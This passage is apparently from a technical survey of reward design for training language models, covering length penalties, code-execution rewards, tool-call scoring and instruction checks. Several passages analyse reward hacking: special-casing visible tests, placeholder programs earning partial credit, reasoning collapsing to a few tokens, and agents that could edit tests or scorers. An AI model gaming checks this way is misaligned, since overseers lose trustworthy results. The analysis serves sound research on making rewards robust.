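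Agents that use tools can do harm without writing anything objectionable, so their reward has to depend on their actions too. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents with graded rubrics, uses two simpler rewards as baselines. Under the first, a set of fixed rules, the agent earns a reward on a harmful request only if it refuses and calls no tool, and on a sensitive request only if every tool it calls is on a safe list. The second multiplies a task-completion score by a guard model's verdict of +1 or -1, and subtracts 0.5 if the task is unfinished. If completion is all or nothing, a safe completion earns 1, an unsafe one -1 and an unfinished task -0.5, so an agent that can't finish safely earns more by stopping.

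For reasoning models, designers must also choose which text to grade. The safety and helpfulness models of Yuan and colleagues score only the final answer, while Qwen3Guard's reward also covers the reasoning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) grades the reasoning and the final answer separately, on a five-point scale of how fully each carries out a harmful request. Flat refusals and safe, useful reframings of the request both get the lowest grade, so a reward based only on this scale would not favor the reframing.

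## Length penalties

Reward models tend to favour long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, whose questions call for paragraph-length answers, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. The team compared answers of similar length from before and after training and found that only 2% of the total reward gain came from anything other than length. That share was 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit.

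The team then dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone, with a score that peaked at a target number of tokens. Simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT model to the original 56% of the time, against 58% for the model trained with the reward model. Any preference for length among the judges can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer text (141 tokens against 118) but a win rate of only 48%.

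Those experiments used small models and weak reward models, but the bias persists in newer ones. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that responses grew longer when they trained Llama 3.1 8B against one of the top-ranked reward models for judging preferences.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, produce long responses for another reason. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward for 50 tokens of working as for 2,000. The extra tokens make responses slower and more expensive. *DLER* (Liu, Dong et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-7B took an average of 93 seconds per response on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and 24 seconds after it was trained to be brief.

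### A fixed cost per token

The plainest penalty charges the same amount for every token. Write $a(y)$ for a correctness score of 1 or 0 and $|y|$ for the number of tokens:

$$R(y) = a(y) - \lambda |y|.$$

A correct answer outscores a wrong one unless it is more than $1/\lambda$ tokens longer. A $\lambda$ small enough to rule that out can still reduce accuracy. Suppose a response of $n$ tokens has probability $p(n)$ of being correct. The expected reward, $p(n) - \lambda n$, peaks where one more token adds $\lambda$ to that probability, so the policy gains by stopping there even if more reasoning would make a correct answer more likely.

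*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) shows the effect in an experiment that used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 1B with $\lambda = 0.005$ and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Within 50 steps, the average response shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Since $1/\lambda$ is 200 tokens, correct answers would nearly always have outscored wrong ones. But shortening the average response by 49 tokens added 0.245 to the average reward, while the drop in accuracy subtracted only 0.183. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the average reward on these problems rose from about 0.15 to 0.21.

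Singhal and colleagues also added a linear length penalty to a preference reward, scaling the penalty to the spread of the reward model's scores. Training failed to raise the reward on two of their three datasets. On the third, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers only 44% of the time.

### Penalties near the limit and at the limit

Many developers only want to stop responses from running out of room. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves most responses alone and adds this term to the correctness reward:

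$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[6pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

The team set $L_{\max}$ to 20,480 tokens and $L_{\text{cache}}$ to 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to -1 at the limit. It is added to a reward of +1 for correct answers and -1 for wrong ones. A correct response of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 0.5, and one that finishes just inside the limit scores about 0, well above the -1 for a short wrong answer.

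The team was mainly concerned about noise in the reward, because a sound argument that gets cut off receives the same low score as a bad one. Leaving truncated responses out of the loss raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36% for a model trained from Qwen2.5-32B. Later, adding the soft penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%. The team added its changes one after another, so each gain may depend on the order.

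Truncation with zero reward is harsher. The trainer stops every response at $L$ tokens and pays only for correct answers that finish in time:

$$R(y) = a(y)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\,|y| \le L\,].$$

Earlier attempts at this lost accuracy, which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA attribute to the training algorithm rather than the penalty. They set $L$ to 4,000 tokens for a model that averaged nearly 8,000, and at the start of training about half of the prompts had no rewarded response among 16 attempts. Later, the model solved up to 40% of prompts on every attempt, and these easy prompts pulled the average length down to about 2,000 tokens, well below the limit. The team discarded both kinds of prompt and sampled replacements. They also divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's own, because truncation made the group estimates noisier. They raised PPO's upper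 clipping bound as well, because the old bound blocked updates to rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to start a new line of reasoning.

The table compares the results, in percent, with those of Laser-DE, an earlier model trained with a more elaborate penalty. Token counts are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
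| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.6 | 55.4 | 7,747 |
| Laser-DE | 93.5 | 55.2 | 3,209 |
| DLER | 94.2 | 55.6 | 2,405 |

When the team used other penalties, including Laser's, with their own training recipe, each gave a different balance of accuracy and length, but none was clearly better than truncation. Truncation also reduces training compute, since no response runs past the limit. On a stronger 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, however, the recipe with a 6,000-token limit cut average length by 55% but lowered the AIME score from 66.4% to 63.5%. The team suspects that public training problems were too easy for that model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled down, to the original model, but this gave up some of the reduction in length.

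### A target length in the prompt

The right length may depend on who is paying. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training prompt, drawing the target $n^*$ at random between 100 and 4,000. Their L1-Exact model received

$$R(y) = a(y) - \alpha\,\big|\,n^* - |y|\,\big|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003.$$

With this $\alpha$, a wrong answer of exactly the right length earns a higher reward than a correct one that misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens. The formula also penalizes answers that are too short, which encourages padding on easy problems. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that writes shopping queries, likewise objects that a policy can fill a prescribed token count with repetition.

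Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1-Exact further with a reward that treats the target as a maximum:

$$R(y) = a(y)\cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n^* - |y|) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big).$$

Wrong answers now earn nothing, whatever their length. A correct answer earns 0.5 at the target length and more if it is shorter. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.0003, the reward falls to zero when the answer is 1,667 tokens over the target. The resulting model, L1-Max, matched the accuracy of a model trained without a length reward under the same 4,000-token context limit, while L1-Exact fell about one percentage point short. L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics, but 20-40% off on unfamiliar kinds of questions. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes the same sequence in a larger developer's model, which was trained for about 300 steps on the exact-length reward and then about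 100 on the maximum-length reward, using targets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### A penalty relative to the other attempts

For Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model released in 2025, Moonshot AI set no number of tokens at all. The trainer samples several responses to a problem and places each on a scale from the shortest to the longest:

$$s_i = 0.5 - \frac{|y_i| - \text{min length}}{\text{max length} - \text{min length}}.$$

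A correct response receives $s_i$, which ranges from +0.5 for the shortest response in the group to -0.5 for the longest. A wrong response receives $\min(0, s_i)$, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. The trainer multiplies this length term by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward. Moonshot AI left the penalty out at the start of training because it slowed early learning.

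### Four responses under three penalties

Suppose the policy writes two correct and two wrong responses to one problem. The table gives each response's reward under a linear length penalty with $\lambda = 0.0002$, truncation at 4,000 tokens, and Kimi's relative term with a weight of 1. The figure in brackets is the advantage from GRPO's formula, although Kimi was trained with a different algorithm.

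| Response | Tokens | Linear cost | Truncation | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 3,000 | 0.4 (+1.18) | 1 (+1.73) | 1.25 (+1.38) |
| B: correct | 8,000 | -0.6 (-0.06) | 0 (-0.58) | 0.63 (+0.43) |
| C: wrong | 1,000 | -0.2 (+0.43) | 0 (-0.58) | 0 (-0.52) |
| D: wrong | 9,000 | -1.8 (-1.55) | 0 (-0.58) | -0.5 (-1.28) |

All three penalties favour A, but they differ on the rest. The linear penalty gives C, the short wrong answer, a higher reward than B, the long correct one, so the update makes C more likely and B slightly less likely. Truncation treats B as a failure. If the problem were harder and no response like A had been sampled, every reward would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from B's correct answer. Only the relative term raises the probability of both correct answers. DAPO's soft penalty would not affect any of the four responses, since none reaches 16,384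 tokens.

The usual way to remove C's advantage is to make the length reward depend on correctness, as L1-Max does by multiplying the two. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate length reward only when the answer is correct. *HMPO* (2026) also multiplies an accuracy reward by a length reward, with a budget that adapts during training. However, correct answers over the budget receive zero, so B would again do no better than C.

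### When responses collapse

A length reward can shorten responses until the model hardly reasons at all. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO under several length rewards, keeping everything else the same, and tested the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
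| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Linear cost, step 400 | 86.8% | 3,279 |
| Linear cost, step 1,200 | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Same bonus, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Adaptive bonus | 88.4% | 2,134 |

The linear penalty was 0.3 for a response that used the full 8,192 tokens, so during training a correct answer always received a higher reward than a wrong one. This collapse also differs from the one on GSM8K. On these test problems, the average reward (correctness minus the length penalty) fell from about 0.75 at step 400 to 0.66 at step 1,200, so training had gone past the point where shortening responses increased the reward.

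GRPO's normalisation may explain the collapse. When all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives those differences full weight however small $\lambda$ is. Lee and colleagues say that the advantages grow without bound as lengths converge, but in their two-response calculation the advantage is always 1. A run with a weight of only 0.01 on the length of wrong answers also collapsed. However, the paper's formula for that run deducts more from shorter wrong answers, which contradicts its text, so the plain linear penalty provides clearer evidence.

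Removing the length term from wrong answers stops this process but leaves the same problem in groups where every answer is correct. That may be why one of the two runs with a correct-only bonus still collapsed. The adaptive version measures length against a budget that follows the recent average for correct answers. It raises the bonus by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and lowers it by 5% when accuracy drops. It avoided collapse, but accuracy on level 5 problems, the hardest, fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The study covers one small model and very few random seeds, which is a real weakness because two runs of the same method can end 25 points apart. Batch-wide normalisation, as in DLER, should also help because it doesn't magnify small length differences.

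Response length can collapse even without a length penalty. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model trained to pick the better of two research ideas, with rewards only for the right choice and the right format. Late in training, its output grew sharply, then dropped to 9 tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to its earlier level. The model could earn the reward without reasoning. Lanchantin and colleagues found that both response length and accuracy collapsed on mathematics problems when they trained quickly with an online form of DPO and kept the reference model fixed. Updating the reference model regularly and training more slowly reduced the risk.

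### Sparing the hard problems

A single token limit suits few problems. *The Halt Vector* (2026) examined 3,000 problems with eight stored attempts at each. Correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. A single limit left 52% of the problems with no usable training signal. Setting each problem's limit at the 30th percentile of the lengths of its correct answers reduced that share to about 1%.

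Recent developers therefore tie the penalty to the policy's success rate. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) starts from a soft penalty like DAPO's and, for correct answers, multiplies it by $s^\gamma$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that solved the problem. With $\gamma = 1$, a correct answer to a problem solved in a quarter of attempts receives a quarter of the penalty. Wrong answers are penalized at a fixed rate, and responses that hit the length limit receive the full penalty, so the policy can't avoid it by writing long responses to problems it never solves. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) gives each problem a length budget and penalizes only the excess, again more heavily when the policy usually succeeds. Its training alternates between phases with and without the penalty to leave room for longer attempts.

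Adaptive penalties make sense in principle, but the results so far are less convincing. When *The Halt Vector* tested per-problem budgets in actual training rather than on stored attempts, the best resulting model scored 83.0% on AMC, another mathematics competition, using 5,996 tokens. A model trained with a global penalty scored 80.3% with 5,911 tokens, and the untrained model scored 81.3% with 6,280. Another run with per-problem budgets, on the full training data, scored 79.2% and saved almost no tokens. Liu and colleagues tried a difficulty-aware version of DLER, with a limit of 2,000 tokens for problems the model usually solved and 4,000 for the rest. It cut the 7B model's average from 2,405 tokens to 2,167, but the AIME score fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

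*APR* (2026) argues that these methods still judge a response as a whole and can't distinguish repetition from a necessary step. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty per reasoning step badly hurt AIME scores. Spreading a total penalty evenly over the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4% with 4,676 tokens, and varying the penalty by step gave the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes DeCS, a token-level method that finds the shortest opening stretch of reasoning that reaches the correct answer, protects it, and penalises what follows.

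### Correcting the reward model or the evaluation

A length penalty offsets a reward model's bias toward long answers but doesn't remove it, so the policy may still gain by padding wherever the reward model's bonus for length exceeds the penalty. Developers can instead try to remove the bias from the reward model. Singhal and colleagues rebalanced the WebGPT preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to -0.13, but accuracy on held-out human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Augmenting the data worked better, with a correlation of 0.35 and an accuracy of 62.5%. Neither fix applies to a reasoning model trained with a verifier, because the verifier has no length bias to remove.

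Length-controlled evaluation adjusts a model's score for response length but doesn't change the training reward. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval estimates what a model's win rate would be if length had no effect on the comparison. Lanchantin and colleagues reported this score and also normalized by length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. They added no length penalty to the reward or the DPO loss, and their models' responses to ordinary chat prompts still grew longer during training. A model can therefore have a good length-controlled score and still write far more than its users want.

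## Rewards from running code and calling tools

Rewarding working code takes more infrastructure than applying a length penalty, which a trainer can compute from the response alone. The trainer has to run the program, and the result depends on the tests and the machine as well as on the model.

### One program from prompt to reward

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama models at Meta on programming-contest problems. In one example, the task is to find the largest remainder from dividing $a$ by $b$, given two whole numbers $l$ and $r$, where $l \le b \le a \le r$. The model is prompted to put its Python code between triple backticks. The trainer extracts this code, runs it on a test input and compares the printed output with the expected output.

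The model's first program printed 13 for a case where the answer is 12. The trainer sent back both numbers and prompted the model to try again. The second program tried every possible $b$, which would have taken about two minutes on the largest case. The default limit was 10 seconds per test, so the trainer reported a timeout. The third program used a formula, passed the visible test and then a set of hidden ones, and earned a reward of +1.

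Code that a model writes during training may loop forever, fill the memory or delete files, so trainers run it in a *sandbox*, isolated from the rest of the system. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that handles eight languages. Each program runs in its own container, with caps on memory, running time and the number of processes. The sandboxes run on separate machines from the training job, and a monitoring program restarts any that crash. Less careful set-ups can halt training. In *RLTF*, a Tencent project, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that a memory fault in a generated program could freeze the standard test code for APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems. They fixed this by running every test in a separate process.

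Running tools can also slow training down, though it does not always. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), 100 training steps on arithmetic puzzles took 5.73 hours without tool calls and 9.21 hours with them, on one GPU. Three other versions with tools, which used different training algorithms or settings, took only 5 to 6.3 hours for roughly the same number of steps.

### How much a failure should cost

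Gehring and colleagues treat all failures alike. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from Salesforce, uses a more common scale that separates failures by how far the program got. Several later systems copied this scale.

| Outcome | RLEF | Four-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | +1 | +1 |
| Runs, but fails a test | -1 | -0.3 |
| Crashes while running | -1 | -0.6 |
| Does not compile | -1 | -1 |

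(RLEF also subtracts 0.2 for an intermediate attempt that contains no valid code.)

The extra levels matter most when no program passes. Suppose GRPO samples eight programs for a hard problem, and four fail a test, three crash and one doesn't compile. On the two-level scale every reward is -1, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. On the four-level scale the mean is -0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.23. Programs that ran but failed a test get an advantage of +0.85, those that crashed get -0.43, and the one that didn't compile gets -2.13. The policy can therefore learn to write code that runs even when it can't yet solve the problem.

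The model may also learn to settle for programs that run without solving the problem. A program that prints a zero and exits scores -0.3. Suppose a serious attempt passes with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes. Its expected reward is $p - 0.6(1-p)$, which exceeds -0.3 only when $p$ is above about 19%. On harder problems, the four-level scale gives the program that prints a zero a higher expected reward than the serious attempt, while the two-level scale always gives the serious attempt the higher expected reward, however small its chance of passing.

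Another kind of partial credit depends on the share of tests passed. Liu and colleagues at Tencent used

$$R_{\text{share}} = -0.3 + 1.3 \cdot \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{tests run}}.$$

APPS problems typically have 20 tests. A program that passes 19 gets a reward of 0.935, and one that passes all 20 gets 1.0. The last test may be the only one that uses an empty list or a very large number, yet passing it adds only 0.065. On a yes-or-no problem, a program that always prints "yes" might pass half the tests and get 0.35. The Tencent team reduced both problems by adding this reward to the four-level one. Passing the last test then raises the total from 0.635 to 2.0, and the program that always prints "yes" gets only 0.05.

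### CodeRL, PPOCoder and RLTF

Early systems mostly tried to get more information from each test run than a single score for the whole program. In CodeRL, a critic network learned to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have. Le and colleagues used the critic's internal representations to estimate how much each token contributed to the outcome. CodeRL trained on stored programs, so execution rewards for code were at least partly offline from the start. The trained model solved a little over 2% of APPS problems on the first attempt.

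*ExecuCritic* (2026) returns to using a critic, alongside a main reward that is 1 if a program passes all hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The critic shares most of its weights with the model that writes the code. It reads each program and produces a written critique and a score from 0 to 1. Because it trains on the coder's latest programs, it can adapt as the coder's mistakes change, unlike a reward model trained once on a fixed dataset.

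*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes PPOCoder, which brought the four-level scale into PPO with a KL penalty. Its reward also measures how closely a program's syntax tree and data flow match those of a reference solution. These scores provide some signal when a program fails, or when a problem has no tests and the trainer can check only whether the code compiles. But they also reward imitating the reference. The syntax score runs from 0 to 1, and if the data-flow score does too, a near-copy of the reference with one fatal mistake could get about 1.7, while a correct program built on a different idea might get little more than 1.

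RLTF used the location of errors. When Python reports that a particular line caused a crash, the trainer applies a penalty to the tokens of that line alone. Timeouts and runaway recursion have no single guilty line, so their penalty covers the whole program. (A crash can also surface some way after the mistake that caused it, in which case the trainer penalises an innocent line.)

The gains were small in absolute terms. Supervised training alone solved 1.30% of APPS problems on the first attempt. The four-level reward raised that to 1.37%, line penalties to 1.41% and the share of tests passed to 1.45%. The total improvement is seven or eight more solutions on 5,000 test problems. The improvement was clearer when the model had 1,000 attempts at each problem, with the success rate rising from 17.8% to 19.9%. Sampling fresh programs during training also helped, as the same rewards gave only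 1.34% when the model trained on stored programs. These models had under a billion parameters, and the results provide little evidence about whether partial credit helps a model that already solves most of its training problems.

### Several attempts and hidden tests

RLEF gives the model test results as well as a numerical reward. The model has up to three attempts, and after each failed attempt the trainer adds the results to the conversation, including error messages and the expected output.

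If the feedback shows expected outputs, the model can copy them into its next program. Gehring and colleagues therefore split the tests into a public set, which supplies the feedback, and a private set. The rollout ends when a program passes the public tests or the model runs out of attempts, and the final reward is +1 only if the last program passes both sets. The split also saves time, because the trainer runs the full test suite only once per rollout.

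The feedback becomes part of the context for the next attempt. The policy gradient uses only the probabilities of tokens the policy generated, so the trainer leaves test results and other tool output out of the loss. Including them would push the model to produce error messages whenever a rollout containing them ended well.

Credit for the final result also has to reach earlier attempts. Gehring and colleagues trained the value model to make one prediction $V_t$ before each attempt, and gave every token in that attempt the same advantage:

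$$A_t = \sum_{i \ge t} R_i - V_t.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, including its KL penalty. Ignoring that penalty, suppose the value model predicts -0.4, -0.6 and 0 before the three attempts, and only the third passes. The advantages are +1.4, +1.6 and +1.0, so the update makes the two wrong programs more likely too. If the third attempt also fails, the advantages are -0.6, -0.4 and -1.0. Over many rollouts, a wrong first program becomes more or less likely depending on how often it leads to a successful repair. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 16.0% of test problems with one value prediction per attempt, compared with 13.7% with one per token.

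To counteract the KL penalty's bias against long responses, the team averaged the log-probabilities over each attempt's tokens instead of adding them up.

### What RLEF achieved

The table shows the percentage of 165 test problems that Llama 3.1 models solved within three attempts. The problems come from CodeContests, a programming-contest benchmark. The supervised models were trained on more than 300,000 successful rollouts. The single-attempt models were trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning but were never shown feedback during training.

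| Model | Before | Supervised | RL, single attempt | RL, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 10.5 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 16.0 |
| 70B | 27.5 | 27.2 | 32.9 | 40.1 |

(The last figure is 38.0 in the paper's text but 40.1 in its tables.) Imitating successful rollouts did not help on these problems, and training on single attempts helped only the larger model.

Most of the gain seems to come from learning to use the feedback. Before training, the models often repeated the same program after seeing that it had failed. The trained models repaired far fewer programs when given test results from an unrelated problem. An 8B model that saw no test results during training solved only 10.9% of problems. When the trained 8B model wrote three independent programs instead of revising one, it solved 9.7% of problems, down from 11.8% before training.

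Training helps less when the model gets more attempts. When the 70B model could write 100 programs per problem and submit 10, training raised its success rate from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues interpret the smaller gain as a loss of variety, since a model that samples widely can already find many of the solutions. The trained models also exceeded the time limit more often on their first attempt, though they produced fewer wrong answers.

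RLEF's 70B model beat the previous best result on the benchmark, set by a GPT-4-based system that solved 29% of problems by choosing 5 solutions from 100 samples. It also beat an earlier Code Llama model trained with PPO and test rewards in a study comparing PPO with DPO. Training the 70B model took about 20 hours on 2,304 GPUs, more than half of which generated rollouts.

### Rewards for tool calls

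A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives values for its parameters. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) scores such calls by comparing them with a stored correct answer. The score depends on the text of the call, so it is a rule-based reward that the trainer can compute without running the tool.

The format reward is 1 if the response has all the required sections in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward awards points for three things: the overlap between the tool names in the response and the correct ones, the overlap between the parameter names, and the number of parameter values that match exactly. Each overlap is the number of items in common divided by the number of distinct items in both lists. The trainer pairs the model's calls with the correct ones in whatever way gives the most points, then rescales the total:

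$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} - 3.$$

Suppose the correct answer is one call to a weather tool, with the city set to "Leeds" and the day to "Friday". The model can earn one point for the tool name, one for the parameter names and two for the values.

| The model's call | Points | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 4 | 3.0 |
| Right, but the day is "Monday" | 3 | 1.5 |
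| Right, but the city is "Leeds, UK" | 3 | 1.5 |
| Leaves out the day | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Wrong tool, with the right parameters and values | 3 | 1.5 |
| Wrong tool, with nothing in common | 0 | -3.0 |

The partial credit lets the policy improve a call piece by piece. But "Leeds, UK" gets no more reward than the wrong day, even though it might work. Taken literally, the formula also gives a call to the wrong tool half the maximum reward if its parameters match. It doesn't penalize a redundant second call to the same tool.

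Qian and colleagues trained models with GRPO on 4,000 examples and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which covers many kinds of tool use. The table gives overall accuracy in percent. The supervised models learned from the same examples.

| Model | Before | Supervised | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 51.2 | 53.0 |
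| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 46.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 43.0 | 44.1 |

GRPO beat supervised training for every Qwen model but made no real difference for Llama. Results on multi-turn tasks remained poor. The 7B model improved from 4% to 18%, and the others stayed below 4%. This is not too surprising, because the team had split longer conversations into single steps for training, with earlier tool results already in the prompt, so the policy never had to continue from the results of its own calls.

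Learning to call tools can also make a model call them when it shouldn't. The smallest Qwen model correctly rejected irrelevant tools in 82% of cases before training, 56% after GRPO and 18% after PPO. Part of the original 82% may be due to the model rarely managing to call any tool. The two larger Qwen models got better at rejecting irrelevant tools after GRPO, so the reward does not always have this effect.

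Qian and colleagues also tried rewarding longer reasoning before a tool call. The models did reason longer, but the smallest Qwen model's overall accuracy fell from 46.2% to 33.2%, and that model rejected irrelevant tools less than 5% of the time. Llama's accuracy barely changed.

*MATCH* (2026) reviews several other designs that make different compromises. Tool-N1 gives credit only for a fully correct result, which removes the odd cases in the table but also the guidance from partial credit. Tool-Zero changes how strict its scoring is during training. OTC-PO adds a penalty for inefficient tool use, and AutoTIR combines correctness and format with a signal for tool misuse. The relative sizes of the format and correctness rewards also matter, particularly after GRPO normalises them.

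### When the tests are wrong

A test suite checks only the cases its author thought of. Dou and colleagues give an example of a program that must behave differently for different ranges of an input number. The program passes all three tests and earns the full reward of 1.0, even though each test runs only 46% of its lines on average. The test inputs are 51, 120 and 211, so the code for even numbers above 200 never runs, and a mistake there would not lower the reward. Coverage tools can identify the lines that no test runs, and a language model can then write more tests. But if the language model gets an expected output wrong, the new test will fail correct programs.

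Tests reject correct programs for other reasons too. The sandbox may lack a library that the program imports. A busy machine may push a slow but correct program past its time limit. Some problems have several valid answers, but the test accepts only one. Missing tests also reduce the usable training data. Gehring and colleagues had to discard 669 of 13,328 training problems because they lacked public or private tests.

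Purely random errors would do limited damage. Suppose tests pass a correct program with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, regardless of anything else about it. If the policy writes a correct program with probability $p$, the chance of a pass is

$$a\,p + b\,(1-p) = b + (a-b)\,p.$$

As long as $a$ is larger than $b$, writing more correct programs still raises the expected reward. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, the incentive is 70% as strong as with perfect tests, and training becomes slower and noisier.

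Errors that the policy can reproduce are worse. If a certain kind of wrong program reliably passes, training makes it more common. GRPO can amplify this on the hardest problems because it gives extra weight to rare successes, including a lone false pass. Wrongly rejecting a correct program discourages the policy from producing it. If two of eight programs are correct and a faulty test rejects one of them, that program gets an advantage of -0.38, the same as the six incorrect programs.

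A model can most easily get a false pass when it can see the tests. In MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the prompt includes the tests used to judge the solution. Liu and colleagues at Tencent note that this sometimes leads models to write a special case for a listed input instead of solving the problem. Hidden tests prevent this, but a program can still exploit whatever they fail to check. An agent that can edit files may also be able to change the tests or the program that runs them, so the hidden tests and the scoring program need to run somewhere the agent's code cannot reach.

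### What a passing program can still lack

Even perfect tests measure only behaviour. Two programs can return the same outputs even though one is much harder to read and maintain. Tests also depend on a fixed specification. If a user asks for a date parser without saying whether the day or the month comes first, a test suite will accept only one order, while a good assistant might ask which one the user wants.

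*Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) gives two programs for computing Fibonacci numbers that would earn the same full reward. The paper suggests that a critic might learn to tell good code from bad among correct programs, but calls this hypothetical. One reason for doubt is that training a critic only to predict test results does not directly teach it to judge readability when both programs pass.

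Static analysis, which inspects code without running it, can measure some of what tests miss. The sandbox from Dou and colleagues reports faults such as confusing variable names and excessive complexity. Using these reports as the only reward would be risky because they can be wrong. In one example, the tool warns that an input of zero would make Python's `range(1, n + 1)` raise an error, but it actually produces an empty sequence. A policy trained on that warning would lose reward for correct code. Simple measures are also easy to inflate. When the team asked GPT-4o to improve Python programs, it added an average of nearly nine comment lines, and a reward for comments would encourage a model to add more whether or not they helped.

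A preference reward can cover these qualities because people consider them when they choose between answers. If two programs both pass, they get the same test reward, so the preference reward decides between them. A language-model judge with a written standard for readability could also make that choice. Neither is a good substitute for running the code, since a confident explanation can make a broken program look better than a working one.

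Adding the scores does not fully prevent that mistake. When all eight programs in a GRPO group fail on the two-level scale, their test rewards are identical, and only the preference reward distinguishes them. GRPO's normalisation then gives the preference differences full weight, as it does with small differences in length, and the update makes the failing program with the highest preference reward more likely.

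## Checks on instructions such as word counts and formats

People often attach conditions to a request, such as a word limit, a list of keywords or a layout. A short program can check many of these conditions from the text of the answer, without running anything the model wrote. But it can't check whether the answer addresses the request. A model trained only on such checks can get much better at meeting the conditions while its answers get worse.

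### From an instruction to a reward

IFEval, the standard test of whether models follow such instructions, has 25 constraint templates, each with a short Python function to check it. For "mention the word *interview* at least 5 times", the function splits the response into words, counts the matches and returns true if there are five or more. Other functions count sentences or look for the asterisks that mark highlighted text.

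Whoever writes a check has to decide whether "well-known" is one word or two, and whether "interviews" counts as a mention of "interview". Models also often open with a line such as "Here is your summary", which breaks a rule about the first word. IFEval therefore has a strict score for the response as written and a loose one that also allows for extra opening or closing lines and some formatting.

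RLVR uses the same functions as a reward. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, took prompts from a public training set and appended up to six constraints to each, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. If $v_i(y)$ is the result of check $i$ on response $y$, the reward is

$$V(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(y),$$

where the weights $w_i$ set how much each constraint counts. GRPO then compares 16 responses to the same prompt. (It did better in their tests than DPO on pairs built with the same checks.)

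By then, IFEval no longer measured progress well. Some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%, and Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on the same 25 templates. They built IFBench, which has 300 test prompts and 58 new constraints, such as putting an emoji after every sentence or writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%. The team also wrote 29 separate constraints for training, so IFBench tests whether a model can follow kinds of instruction it wasn't trained on.

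Variety in the training data helped. Training with five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, although no IFBench prompt has more than two. Models did worse on IFEval when the numbers in the training constraints never overlapped with those in the test, for example when training used limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test asked for fewer than 20.

### Better compliance and worse answers

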